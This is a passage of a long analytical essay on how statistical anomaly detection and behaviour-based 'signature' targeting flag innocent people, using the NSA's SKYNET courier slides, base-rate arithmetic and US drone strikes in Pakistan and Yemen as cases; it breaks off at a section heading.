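On an ordinary day, a fighter is about 55 times as likely as a civilian to be flagged. After the order, both have a 5% chance of being flagged, so using flags to find fighters works no better than picking people at random.

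That may be too pessimistic, since fighters also change their behaviour when an attack is coming. But even if all 2,000 fighters scored above the threshold, precision would be only 4%, less than half its earlier value. And 5% is a modest assumption for a place where most people leave home within weeks.

The staff would notice the workload first. At 20 minutes per flag, 1,000 flags would take about 42 analysts an eight-hour shift, and 50,000 would take more than 2,000 analysts. The obvious response, raising the threshold until the list is back to 1,000 names, would reduce the workload but not restore the precision, because the list would now hold the people whose evacuation was most unusual. They might include an ambulance driver who kept going north while everyone else went south, or a son who turned back for his father.

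### A guarantee on false alarms

Statisticians have a method, conformal prediction, that sets a threshold with a provable limit on false alarms. It starts with a calibration set, *n* records from people whom the agency takes to be innocent, each with an anomaly score. For a new person, the software computes

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) ÷ (*n* + 1)

If four of 9,999 calibration records score at least as high as the new person, *p* is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. If the software flags everyone whose *p* is at or below some level α, the chance that it flags a randomly chosen innocent person is at most α.

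The proof assumes that the new person is innocent and that their record is exchangeable with the calibration records, meaning that every order in which the records could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to hold any rank, so the chance that it lands in the top 0.1% is at most 0.1% (ties only make the software less likely to flag someone). This bound holds even if the detector is crude, and for data of any shape. In a city of one million, an α of 0.001 would flag at most about 1,000 innocent people a day on average.

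This limit is an average over everyone, so it would still hold if the detector flagged the same 1,000 journalists, medics and traders every day and never flagged anyone else.

Researchers can also limit the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged cases that are false discoveries. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) does this by comparing new cases with a reference set. A discovery is false here only if the flagged case follows the same distribution as the reference data. A woman who travels 300 kilometres to a funeral may well not follow that distribution, in which case flagging her counts as a correct discovery. An agency using this method for targeting could truthfully guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 10% even if every person it flagged was a civilian.

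Even the narrower guarantee fails under drift. Once the city has emptied, today's innocent residents are no longer exchangeable with those who supplied the calibration scores last month. Their scores are higher as a group, so more of them rank near the top. In the invented city, with calibration data from before the order, 5% of residents would have a *p* at or below 0.001, fifty times the guaranteed rate. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies because its main assumption, exchangeability, has failed, and this failure can't be detected from an individual's *p*.

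### Ways of making a detector more tolerant

The most natural repair is to take context into account. Software could compare evacuees with other evacuees and night-shift workers with other night-shift workers. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals, where a count is novel or ordinary only in relation to the time of day. However, each context needs its own calibration records. With *n* records, *p* can't fall below 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so a threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999 records for every context. If the agency has records for only 49 comparable people, such as nurses from one district on the second day of an evacuation, *p* can't fall below 0.02. The software must then either flag none of them or accept a false-alarm rate twenty times as high. On the first morning of an evacuation, there are no comparable records.

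A second approach looks for changes in the whole group before judging anybody in it. *USAD* (2026) compares batches of images rather than single images, and lets a batch differ from the reference by an acceptable amount. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless batches, two versions of the test still caught more than 99.5% of batches that an attacker had altered. But in that experiment the harmless shift was smaller than the hostile one. In an evacuated city the harmless shift is enormous, and any hostile one is tiny by comparison. Software could still subtract the common movement, so that travelling south with 400,000 neighbours no longer raised a person's score. That would help most evacuees, but not people who stayed behind with a disabled relative, left late or went back.

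Updating the baseline is harder than it sounds. Research on factory inspection, where lighting and position also change harmlessly, offers some encouragement. *Renormaly* (2026) found that adding just a few images of good products, taken under the new conditions, recovers most of the accuracy that detectors had lost. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), however, two simple changes in how the camera captured images lowered detectors' AUROC by between 9.7 and 34.1 points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Recalibration can correct the detectors whose scores had all merely shifted, but not those that could no longer tell good products from bad ones under the new conditions.

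Factory staff also know which products are good, whereas an army updating its baseline during an evacuation has no list of residents it knows to be innocent. It could reasonably include everyone, since almost everyone is a civilian, but then it has to decide how far back to look. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) treats normality as a series of distinct regimes, each with its own data, and doesn't assume that a new date means a new regime. The idea suits a war zone, but the regimes there may be too short to learn from. In Khan Younis, a 28-day baseline like the one Azarijoo and colleagues used, ending in late November, would have described a city that was about to lose more than half its people.

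Analysts could also correct the software whenever they find that a flag was harmless. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) tested this on photographs of manufactured goods, adding the corrections to the detector's memory. The corrections improved results for some products and worsened them for others. For pills, accuracy fell round by round and ended 0.023 below its starting point. With a filter on what could enter the memory, it ended 0.007 above the starting point, and only one product category still got significantly worse. So feedback can work if someone controls it carefully. It also needs true answers, but an analyst looking at a flagged phone usually has only more of the same sort of data, so marking a flag as harmless because the person "looks like a trader" would mean correcting the software with a guess.

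The last remedy is for the software to return no score when conditions differ too much from those it learned. Detecting the change is the easy part. In the invented city, staff expect about 1,000 flags a day. If residents were flagged independently of one another, the standard deviation would be about 32. Families travel together, so the true variation is larger, but no ordinary day produces 50,000 flags. A rule that suspends scoring whenever the count triples would have caught the problem by the first evening.

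Abstaining is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require knowledge of the new normal, so it looks like the safest for civilians. It is also the hardest to accept, because the software stops giving scores just when commanders most want them. Abstention protects people if staff go back to requiring independent evidence for anyone without a score, but not if they read "unknown" as "not cleared".

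### Attackers who look ordinary

Every form of tolerance widens the range of behaviour that the software ignores, and that range can include hostile behaviour. If the software does not flag anyone who travels with a column of evacuees, it will not flag a fighter in the column. A continually updated baseline will also absorb hostile activity that builds up slowly. A fighter whose records look like everyone else's is what Boult and colleagues call an imperceptible novelty, and the software cannot detect it.

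Fighters would look like civilians to some extent even without deliberate concealment, because they also have jobs, families and funerals. Deliberate imitation makes them harder to tell apart. *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a government-run test on simulated data, nine detectors mostly found fewer than 40% of the movements designed to pass as routine.

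Security officials can fairly object that a detector tuned to spare mourners and evacuees will miss people who mean to kill. The objection is stronger when the score is better at separating fighters from civilians. On an ordinary day in the invented city, doubling the threshold might spare several hundred civilians but miss a few dozen fighters whom the software would otherwise have flagged, which is a painful trade-off. After the evacuation order, fighters and civilians exceed the threshold at the same rate. A tolerance wide enough to clear 49,000 of the 50,000 people flagged would probably also clear 98 of the 100 fighters among them, but the flags had given no reason to suspect those 98 more than anyone else.

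## How many innocent people does a small error rate flag?

Three numbers determine what share of the people on a list of flags are innocent, and the formula that combines them is short.

### Bayes' rule

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of the group's members whom the software flags) and *f* the false-positive rate. A population of *N* people contains *N* × *b* members, and the software flags *N* × *b* × *d* of them. It also contains *N* × (1 − *b*) innocent people, and the software flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those. Precision is the number of members flagged divided by the number of people flagged, so *N* cancels:

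precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule. In the invented district of 1,000 people, *b* was 0.02, *d* was 0.8 and *f* was 0.05, which gives 0.016 ÷ 0.065, or about 25%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged person is a member equal the odds before the flag, *b* to (1 − *b*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *d* ÷ *f*. When members are rare, a flagged person is more likely than not to be a member only if the false-positive rate *f* is below about *b* × *d*. If one person in 10,000 belongs to the group, *f* has to be below about one in 10,000, even if the software never misses a member.

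In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how small error rates affect software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by two break-ins. If the software catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. Missing 30% of the intrusive records lowers that share only to 58%, but wrongly flagging one harmless record in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

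A quoted error rate, such as the 10% reported for Lavender, therefore means little unless we know whether it is a share of all innocent people or of the people flagged.

### The courier experiment

SKYNET is the best public example of these numbers in an intelligence setting. The main source is a set of NSA slides dated 5 June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published. The analysts were looking for couriers who served Al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had good reason to, since the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking one of his couriers through phone records.

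The analysts searched about 55 million "selectors" seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. A selector here is roughly a phone, so the figure isn't a count of people. They computed 80 features of each phone's calls, contacts and travel, and looked for phones with features like those of couriers, rather than following chains of calls from known suspects. A companion slide deck lists the kinds of behaviour they had in mind, including overnight trips, visits to airports and a phone that only receives calls.

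The analysts had seven known courier phones to train on. Their first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. In early tests it had an error rate of 10–20%, at the setting where the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal. It did much worse once the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and didn't belong to the NSA or its closest allies. To catch half the couriers, it had to flag 20% of random phones, or 43% in a version that used only features of outgoing activity. A coin toss would have caught half the couriers by flagging 50% of random phones.

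The analysts then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree classifies a phone using a series of yes-or-no questions about its record, such as whether it connected to more than ten phone masts in a week. During training, the software picks the questions that best separate phones labelled "courier" from the rest, using a different random part of the data for each tree. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as "courier".

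The analysts tested the forest by removing one of the seven courier phones, training on the other six and many random Pakistani phones, and checking how highly the missing phone scored. They repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones, which they assumed were innocent. With the threshold low enough to catch half the couriers, the forest flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The slide's heading describes very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

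Seven examples are very few, so the NSA analysts searched internal intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added phones from those reports to the training data. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%. However, the analysts kept only phones whose travel patterns looked "interesting", so the forest was partly learning what they already thought a courier's travel looked like. The forest also did slightly worse on mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The closing slide pairs the new false alarm rate with the earlier version's mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10.

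As a second check, the analysts ranked all 55 million phones and counted how many of the top ones were "tasked", meaning the NSA had already selected them for surveillance.

| | Random choice | Seven known couriers | With phones from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms when half the couriers are missed | 50% | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| Tasked phones in the top 500 | 0.64 | 5 | 21 |
| Tasked phones in the top 100 | 0.13 | 1 | 6 |

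The slides describe the top-100 results as a 7-fold and then a 46-fold improvement over random choice. The 7-fold figure is based on a single phone. A tasked phone, meaning one the NSA was already watching, is also not necessarily a courier's phone. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and a person identified only as "Sikh Extremist". If 500 phones chosen at random would include an average of 0.64 tasked phones, then about 70,000 of the 55 million phones were tasked, far more than any plausible number of couriers.

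Some of the 21 may be phones that the forest was trained on. The analysts took the added phones from the agency's own reports, so the agency was probably watching many of them, and the slides don't mention removing them from the ranking. If they stayed in, part of the jump from 5 to 21 would show only that the forest could identify phones it was trained on.

### 99,000 phones or 4,400

If the false alarm rates hold for all 55 million phones in the country, the forest would wrongly flag 99,000 phones at a rate of 0.18% and 4,400 at 0.008%. Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which nobody has published. Suppose there were 2,000, each with one phone, and the forest caught half of them. At the higher false alarm rate, it would flag 100,000 phones in total, including 1,000 couriers' phones, for a precision of 1%. At the lower rate, it would flag 5,400 in total, and precision would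 be 18.5%.

| Couriers (assumed) | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 18.5% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 69% |

With 2,000 couriers, a flag from the improved forest would still be strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a phone belongs to a courier by 0.5 ÷ 0.00008, or 6,250. But those odds start at about 1 to 27,500, so the flag raises them only to about 1 to 4.4. For a flagged phone to be more likely than not a courier's, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.0018%, less than a quarter of the rate the analysts reported.

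Assuming that random phones are innocent makes the NSA's results look slightly worse. With 2,000 couriers in the country, a random sample of 100,000 phones should include three or four of them. The improved forest flagged only about eight phones in that sample, and one or two of those could have been real couriers whom the analysts counted as false alarms. Allowing for this raises precision from 18.5% to about 23%. But the false-alarm rate depends on only about eight phones and could easily have been quite different with another sample, and the detection rate depends on just seven couriers.

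### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It lists the owner as "PROB" (probably) Ahmad Zaidan and describes him as a member of Al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. ZME Science later called him the highest-rated person on the whole list, but the slide ranks the phone first only among those on that route.

The forest also didn't produce the description. The slide gives Zaidan's number in TIDE, a US government database of more than a million people with suspected links to terrorism. The Intercept inferred that the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. If so, the score added only that his phone's movements and calls resembled a courier's. The slide contains no evidence that he belonged to either organisation, and he denied belonging to either.

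Zaidan's work is enough to explain the resemblance. He interviewed bin Laden several times and covered the wedding of bin Laden's son. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 someone left another tape at his office gate. A reporter on that beat visits the cities that couriers visit and talks to some of the same people. The slides don't show which features raised his score, so this is an inference, but no better explanation has come out. Peter Bergen, a journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, told The Intercept that by this standard "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect". Zaidan told The Intercept that nobody minded when Bergen or the British reporter Robert Fisk met bin Laden, but that a non-Westerner who did the same came under suspicion.

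The match made some sense as a lead. In a letter of May 2010, bin Laden worried that somebody might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", and might hide a tracking chip in their belongings before a meeting. An analyst looking for bin Laden's couriers could reasonably take an interest in the phone of someone who met them, but the match would be no reason to attack that person. The flag could therefore be useful for surveillance and still be a false positive in a search for couriers.

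Zaidan was harmed even without a strike. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," he said, and he feared someone else might kill him and let America take the blame. After the reports, Al Jazeera moved him from Islamabad to its headquarters in Qatar, according to Courthouse News. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, warned that treating such reporting as evidence of terrorism could deter other journalists in Pakistan, where interviewing militants is routine (CPJ (2015)).

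Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's transitional president in August 2025. Jordan Daily calls him a former figure in the Muslim Brotherhood, which conflicts with his earlier denial. That is relevant to the slide's Muslim Brotherhood label, but it isn't evidence that he belonged to Al-Qaeda or carried its messages.

### Patrick Ball's criticism

SKYNET became widely known in February 2016, when Ars Technica published an article by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup with a headline suggesting that the program "may be killing thousands of innocent people". Their main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which produces statistics on human rights abuses.

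Ball thought that seven known couriers were too few to train or test a model. He also said that if the NSA had tested the model on the records it was trained on, the results would be "ridiculously optimistic". The "if" got lost in some retellings. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* told readers that the NSA did not appear to have tested SKYNET on new data. For the couriers, that is wrong, because the analysts hid each phone from the forest before scoring it. (If one man owned two of the seven phones, though, hiding one would have left his other phone in the training data.)

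Ball's objection may still apply to the innocent phones. The slides don't specify whether the 100,000 random phones used in training were the same 100,000 used in testing. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes the test as though they were. A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples, so a forest trained on all 100,000 phones with the label "not a courier" would rarely flag them in the test. It would flag new phones more often, so 0.18% and 0.008% would both underestimate the false-positive rate, which by Axelsson's reasoning is the most important number to get right.

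Ball also pointed out that the model would overlook terrorists who don't resemble the ones used to train it. The analysts could measure misses only among couriers they already knew. A courier who travelled by bus and carried no phone wasn't in the data, so the true share missed was probably higher than half.

### An experiment and a ranked list

Martin Robbins replied to Ars Technica in The Guardian, and Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* presented his doubts alongside Ball's criticism. In *Bureaucratic Agency*, Gerwitz (2016) summarises the Guardian's argument that the method is a normal way to sift a large dataset for candidates, that the candidates are leads for tracking an organisation and not likely targets, and that the slides present an experiment that was not yet in operation.

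The slides clearly support describing SKYNET as an experiment. They call the findings "preliminary" and present the tasked phones near the top only as a hopeful sign that the detector works "in the wild". What happened to the candidates afterwards is less clear. The companion deck shows SKYNET's output going to analysts for triage, which fits the idea that the candidates were treated as leads, but the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the information. SKYNET could also have gone into operation after the slides leaked.

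Another reply is that the NSA would get 99,000 false alarms only if it set the threshold to catch half the couriers and then acted on every phone above it. The slides suggest that the analysts were at least as interested in the top of the ranking, and a team that can investigate 500 phones will start with the top 500. The Intercept's *GHOSTMACHINE*, a separate set of NSA slides, says that analysts often end up with too many identifiers of "possible interest" and proposes better prioritisation with "highly adjustable thresholds" for follow-on work.

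This is a good answer to the 99,000 figure, but the precision of the shorter list is still unknown. The top 500 of 55 million is one phone in 110,000. The analysts tested only 100,000 random phones, of which fewer than one would be expected to score this highly, so the test can't measure how common false alarms are at that level. The only evidence about the top 500 is that 21 of them, or 4.2%, were tasked phones. The other 479 could be mostly undiscovered couriers, or mostly lorry drivers and reporters. The analysts noted finding many untasked phones with interesting travel patterns, but the slides contain no record of anyone identifying the owners.

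The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) treats SKYNET as a case of the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare the thing sought is. It also notes that many people found it hard to believe that nobody at the NSA had spotted the problem. The slides support those doubters. The analysts compared their results with random choice and measured how many tasked phones were in the top 100, as a statistician would when looking for something rare. They seem to have understood the base rate reasonably well, but they lacked a set of true answers.

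### The claim that SKYNET killed thousands

No published document shows that SKYNET led to any deaths. The claim that it led to thousands, which Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeats, is based on the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004. That figure includes everyone killed in the drone campaign, whatever intelligence led to each strike, and the count starts eight years before the courier slides.

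ZME Science dates the targeting to "as early as 2007". That date may come from the ACLU catalogue, which dates the companion deck to 8 January 2007, but The Intercept describes the deck as a 2012 presentation. 8 January 2007 is probably the date of the NSA classification manual, which the agency's documents from those years routinely cite on their covers.

The United States cannot have attacked everyone the software flagged, because even the lower estimate of 4,400 false alarms from a single run is larger than the death toll of the drone campaign up to 2016.

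In 2017 Zaidan sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains that he had to give enough facts to support an inference that he was on such a list, and couldn't. The judge observed that he had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike. The ruling concerned what Zaidan could plead when the government had not been required to disclose anything, so it doesn't prove that the SKYNET list had no connection to strikes.

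There are reasons to suspect that SKYNET's scores contributed to drone strikes. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other documents from Snowden show that the United States often identified drone targets partly through phone records and tracking. A high score could have led analysts to watch a phone, and what they collected could have led to a strike on its owner. Each step is plausible, but nobody has documented the whole sequence for any person SKYNET flagged.

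Gerwitz accepts most of the Guardian's corrections and thinks the headline also misdirected people's anger. He argues that if bad software had chosen the victims, the remedy would be better software, and nobody would need to ask whether officials should be killing people by remote control or how much risk to innocent people they accept. The officials who ran the drone campaign had in fact been approving signature strikes, which need no scoring software.

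## What happened when people were struck for behaviour and not identity?

In 2008 the United States widened its drone campaign in Pakistan from named leaders of Al-Qaeda and the Taliban to unidentified people whose behaviour looked militant. Such attacks, known as signature strikes, may have begun earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the first US targeted killing outside a battlefield, in Yemen in November 2002, was a signature strike. At best it was only partly one, because American and Yemeni forces had tracked down a known man, Abu Ali al-Harithi, and attacked him along with the men travelling with him.

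Officials debated each name before a personality strike. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law based on more than 130 interviews, relays press accounts of a Pentagon video conference in which over 100 officials reviewed slides on suspects. It could take five or six attempts to add a name to the list, and President Obama made the final decision. The two law schools could not establish what procedure, if any, governed signature strikes.

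Knowing the target's name did not protect bystanders. Reprieve, a British legal charity, counted 1,147 people killed in attempts to kill 41 named men. But a personality strike at least starts with someone officials have investigated as an individual, whereas the decision to launch a signature strike depends on how they interpret behaviour.

### Fourteen signatures

The US government never published its list of signatures. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, collected examples that officials, mostly anonymous, had given reporters since 2008. The earliest was a convoy that looked like those of Al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run. Others were training camps, bomb-making, travel in or out of a known Al-Qaeda compound, large groups of armed men, and "consorting with known militants". The loosest definition came from Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, who said it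 was any male between 20 and 40. One senior official repeated a joke that the CIA would mistake "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp. The rules for Yemen were reportedly stricter and required that an Al-Qaeda leader or a plot against Americans be involved.

All of these searches look for resemblances. The officials described days of drone surveillance combined with other intelligence, and did not mention scoring software.

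The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined the signatures in an article whose abstract appears in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012). According to the UCLA International Institute (2013), which reported on a lecture he gave, he asks whether the behaviour would make someone a lawful target and whether the attacker has enough evidence that the person was really doing it. A strike is lawful only if both answers are yes. His answers to the first question sort 14 signatures like this:

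| Shows a lawful target | Might, depending on the facts | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Armed men travelling towards the fighting | Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity |
| Transporting weapons | "Facilitating" terrorism | Consorting with known militants |
| Handling explosives | Running an Al-Qaeda training camp | Armed men in trucks in an area Al-Qaeda controls |
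| An Al-Qaeda compound | Training to join Al-Qaeda | A "suspicious" compound in such an area |
| An Al-Qaeda training camp | A rest area for fighters | |

For example, "facilitating" makes someone a lawful target if it means guiding an armed group or bringing it ammunition during a battle, but not if it means recruiting, fundraising or giving fighters a meal.

A truck full of armed men appears in both the second and third columns. The cases differ in where the men are going and why, which an overhead camera can't show. Heller also notes that nearly all men in Yemen are armed, so carrying a rifle there is almost no evidence that a man is a fighter.

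Even the first column is disputed. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, making or transporting weapons counts as direct participation in hostilities only when it is an integral part of a specific military operation. On the other hand, the laws of war require an attacker to have enough evidence that a target is a fighter, and to presume civilian status in cases of doubt, but they have never required the attacker to know the target's name.

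Heller thought the evidence was often too thin. Confirming that someone belongs to an armed group can require long surveillance, intercepted calls and informants. Low-ranking men seldom justify that effort, and the American agencies were unlikely to have such sources in the border areas of Pakistan. An official had told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that the CIA made sure its targets were people whose actions over time had made the threat obvious.

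### A meeting about a mine

On 17 March 2011 a US drone fired at least two missiles at about 40 men sitting in two circles at a bus depot in Datta Khel, in Pakistan's North Waziristan region. A US official later described the targets as a large group of heavily armed men, some clearly connected to Al-Qaeda, who all "acted in a manner consistent with A.Q.-linked militants". Another said, "These people weren't gathering for a bake sale. They were terrorists." Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, includes both statements in its case file.

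The men were holding a jirga, a tribal council, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. According to Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, those present included 35 government-appointed elders, and the organisers had told the local army post about the meeting ten days in advance. Some of the weapons may have belonged to the tribal police, a government-run armed force. Survivors told the researchers that they felt safe because they thought drones attacked only terrorists and people working against the government.

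Some Taliban members were there too, but accounts differ on how many. The Tech (2011) cited an intelligence official the next day who said that 13 of the 32 people at the meeting were Taliban fighters, 11 of whom died. Taliban sources told a Pakistani newspaper that 12 of the 26 dead were theirs. The Associated Press investigated on the ground and counted 42 dead, four of them apparently Taliban. The local authority's internal record listed 41 dead and noted a fear that all were local tribesmen. Only the US government maintained that everyone killed was a militant.

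The Taliban were at the meeting because they were the effective authority in the area. They settled disputes between tribes and taxed the mines' exports, so an agreement made without them was unlikely to last. "Consorting with known militants" therefore describes anyone doing business there, much as it describes a journalist like Ahmad Zaidan. An analyst could have correctly recognised a Taliban commander in the circle and still misjudged the purpose of the meeting.

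The strike may not have been only a misinterpretation. Airwars relays reports from unnamed sources that the US ambassador tried to stop it but the CIA's chief overruled him, and that a US official called the strike retaliation for Pakistan's imprisonment of a CIA contractor.

### A convoy in Yemen

On 12 December 2013 a US drone fired four missiles at a convoy of 11 vehicles on a mountain road near Rad'a, killing at least 12 men and wounding at least 15 other people. Human Rights Watch's *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014) reconstructs the attack from interviews with eight relatives and witnesses, and with officials and journalists. Its researchers did not visit the site because of security concerns.

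The convoy was a wedding procession taking a bride to the groom's village. From the air, an observer would have seen a line of vehicles carrying 50 to 60 people, nearly all of them adult men. One Yemeni official said that many had assault rifles. Yemeni weddings are segregated by sex, and men in tribal areas commonly bring rifles to them.

Unnamed US officials said their target was Shawqi al-Badani, who was wounded and escaped. If so, this was a personality strike, and the convoy's behaviour mattered only in judging who else was in it. The relatives said they had never heard of al-Badani. But a Yemeni official named a second wanted man, Nasr al-Hotami, and some witnesses told the journalist Iona Craig that al-Hotami had been in the pickup truck that the first missile hit. One of the drivers said three or four men had jumped out of that truck and fled just before the missile hit.

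So the Americans may have been right that a militant was present. US officials described all 12 of the dead as militants, but Human Rights Watch concluded that some, if not all, of the dead and wounded were civilians. It also asked why US forces, if they were tracking a known man, could not have attacked before or after the wedding. The provincial governor and a Yemeni general called the killings a mistake, and the families received nearly $159,000 and 101 rifles, a traditional gesture of apology. PBS's *U.S. drone strike may have killed up to a dozen civilians* (2014) reports that the government refused to publish the details of two investigations.

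### Four occupants, six bodies

In January 2015 a CIA drone destroyed a compound in Pakistan, near the Afghan border, and six bodies were recovered from the rubble. The World (2015) reports that the decision to strike was based on pattern-of-life intelligence, which indicated a legitimate target without showing who it was. After weeks of aerial surveillance, analysts had concluded that Al-Qaeda used the compound and that exactly four people were inside, according to a Washington Post article quoted in emptywheel's *Brennan's Addiction to Signature Strikes Killed Weinstein*.

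Two of the dead were hostages: Warren Weinstein, an American whom Al-Qaeda had held since 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian held since 2012. PBS quotes Obama as saying that officials had believed no civilians were present after hundreds of hours of surveillance.

The analysts seem to have been right about the compound. The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an Al-Qaeda leader whose presence the CIA had not known about. Englund, in *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?*, calls it a significant tactical victory that the hostages' deaths overshadowed. (He also counts the propagandist Adam Gadahn among the dead, but the White House said that Gadahn had probably died in a separate operation.)

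Fox News' *Should WH change drone policy after hostage deaths?* cites a New York Times report that investigators thought the captors had either kept the hostages inside throughout the surveillance or brought them in during a gap. An official told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the surveillance was "near-persistent" but not constant (*Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim's family*, 2016). An Italian autopsy found no blast wounds on Lo Porto, which suggests that he suffocated, perhaps underground. Andrea Saccucci, the family's lawyer, found it hard to believe that the captors had kept him underground 24 hours a day for a month.

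If a prisoner was kept in a locked room, more hours of the same surveillance would not have helped, because a pattern of life built from aerial video includes only the people who come outside.

The government admitted this error, identified the victims and apologised, which was unusual. Human Rights Watch noted in 2014 that the United States had officially acknowledged only two of its strikes in Yemen since 2009, the two that killed three Americans. The victims most likely to be identified were those whom a Western government was already looking for, so the known errors are a poor guide to how often errors happened.

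### Counting the dead

For years, US officials put civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan at zero or in single digits. The most widely used independent counts come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law cite the Bureau's figures for Pakistan, and The Intercept (2018) gives the Bureau's totals for three countries. In July 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence published an official total for strikes outside war zones since Obama took office, and the Bureau compared it with its own count for the same period.

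| Place and period | Who counted | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2004 to September 2012 | Bureau | 2,562–3,325 | 474–881 |
| Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, 2001 to 2018 | Bureau | 4,100–6,200 | 600–1,250 |
| Outside war zones, 2009 to 2015 | US government | 2,436–2,697 | 64–116 |
| Outside war zones, 2009 to 2015 | Bureau | | 380–801 |

For the same seven years, the Bureau's civilian count is six to seven times the government's. None of these figures separates signature strikes from personality strikes, so they can't show which kind killed more civilians.

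Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Obama's officials reportedly counted men of military age in a strike zone as militants unless later intelligence cleared them. The two sides also used different evidence. After Datta Khel, US officials told the Associated Press that about half as many people had died as villagers reported, citing the number of people visible on surveillance. A local farmer, Gul Ahmed, said 42 caskets stood in a row at the funeral, and gave the victims' names.

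The independent counts have weaknesses too. Outsiders could rarely enter North Waziristan, and many press reports simply repeated an anonymous official's claim that the dead were "militants". A relative may also have good reason to call a dead fighter a civilian. The Bureau publishes wide ranges because of this uncertainty, and its upper figure could still be too low if some strikes went unreported.

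The official count has a more basic problem. The US official who defended the Datta Khel strike cited the men's behaviour, which was also the reason for attacking them. If the behaviour that prompts a strike is also used as evidence that it hit militants, almost every signature strike will count as a success.

### The case for signature strikes

The government had serious reasons for the practice. Fighters based in Pakistan were crossing into Afghanistan to attack American troops, and few were on any list of names. Dennis Blair, a former Director of National Intelligence, described one signature as armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the border. If the government had waited to identify each man, most would have crossed.

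John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, argued in 2012 that drones spare American personnel the danger of a raid and can distinguish terrorists from civilians with "surgical" precision. Capture was often impractical in places that Pakistan's own army barely controlled. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, in a report highly critical of the strikes, acknowledge that some residents of the border region supported attacks on groups that had killed many local people. But in a national poll in 2012, only 17% of Pakistanis favoured drone strikes on extremist leaders, even if the United States carried them out with Pakistan's government.

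The strongest claim that signature strikes were effective came from a US official, who said in 2011 that they had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had. But Heller, who quotes the claim, also says that the vast majority of drone strikes were signature strikes, so the higher total doesn't show that each strike was more effective. If there were four signature strikes for every personality strike, for example, each signature strike would have killed half as many wanted terrorists on average as each personality strike.

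Most of the people killed were of low rank, even by official accounts. Heller cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers. Officials replied that a man of apparently low rank can still be key to how an organisation functions. This may be true, but it is much harder to check than whether his name is on a list.

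### The rules since 2013

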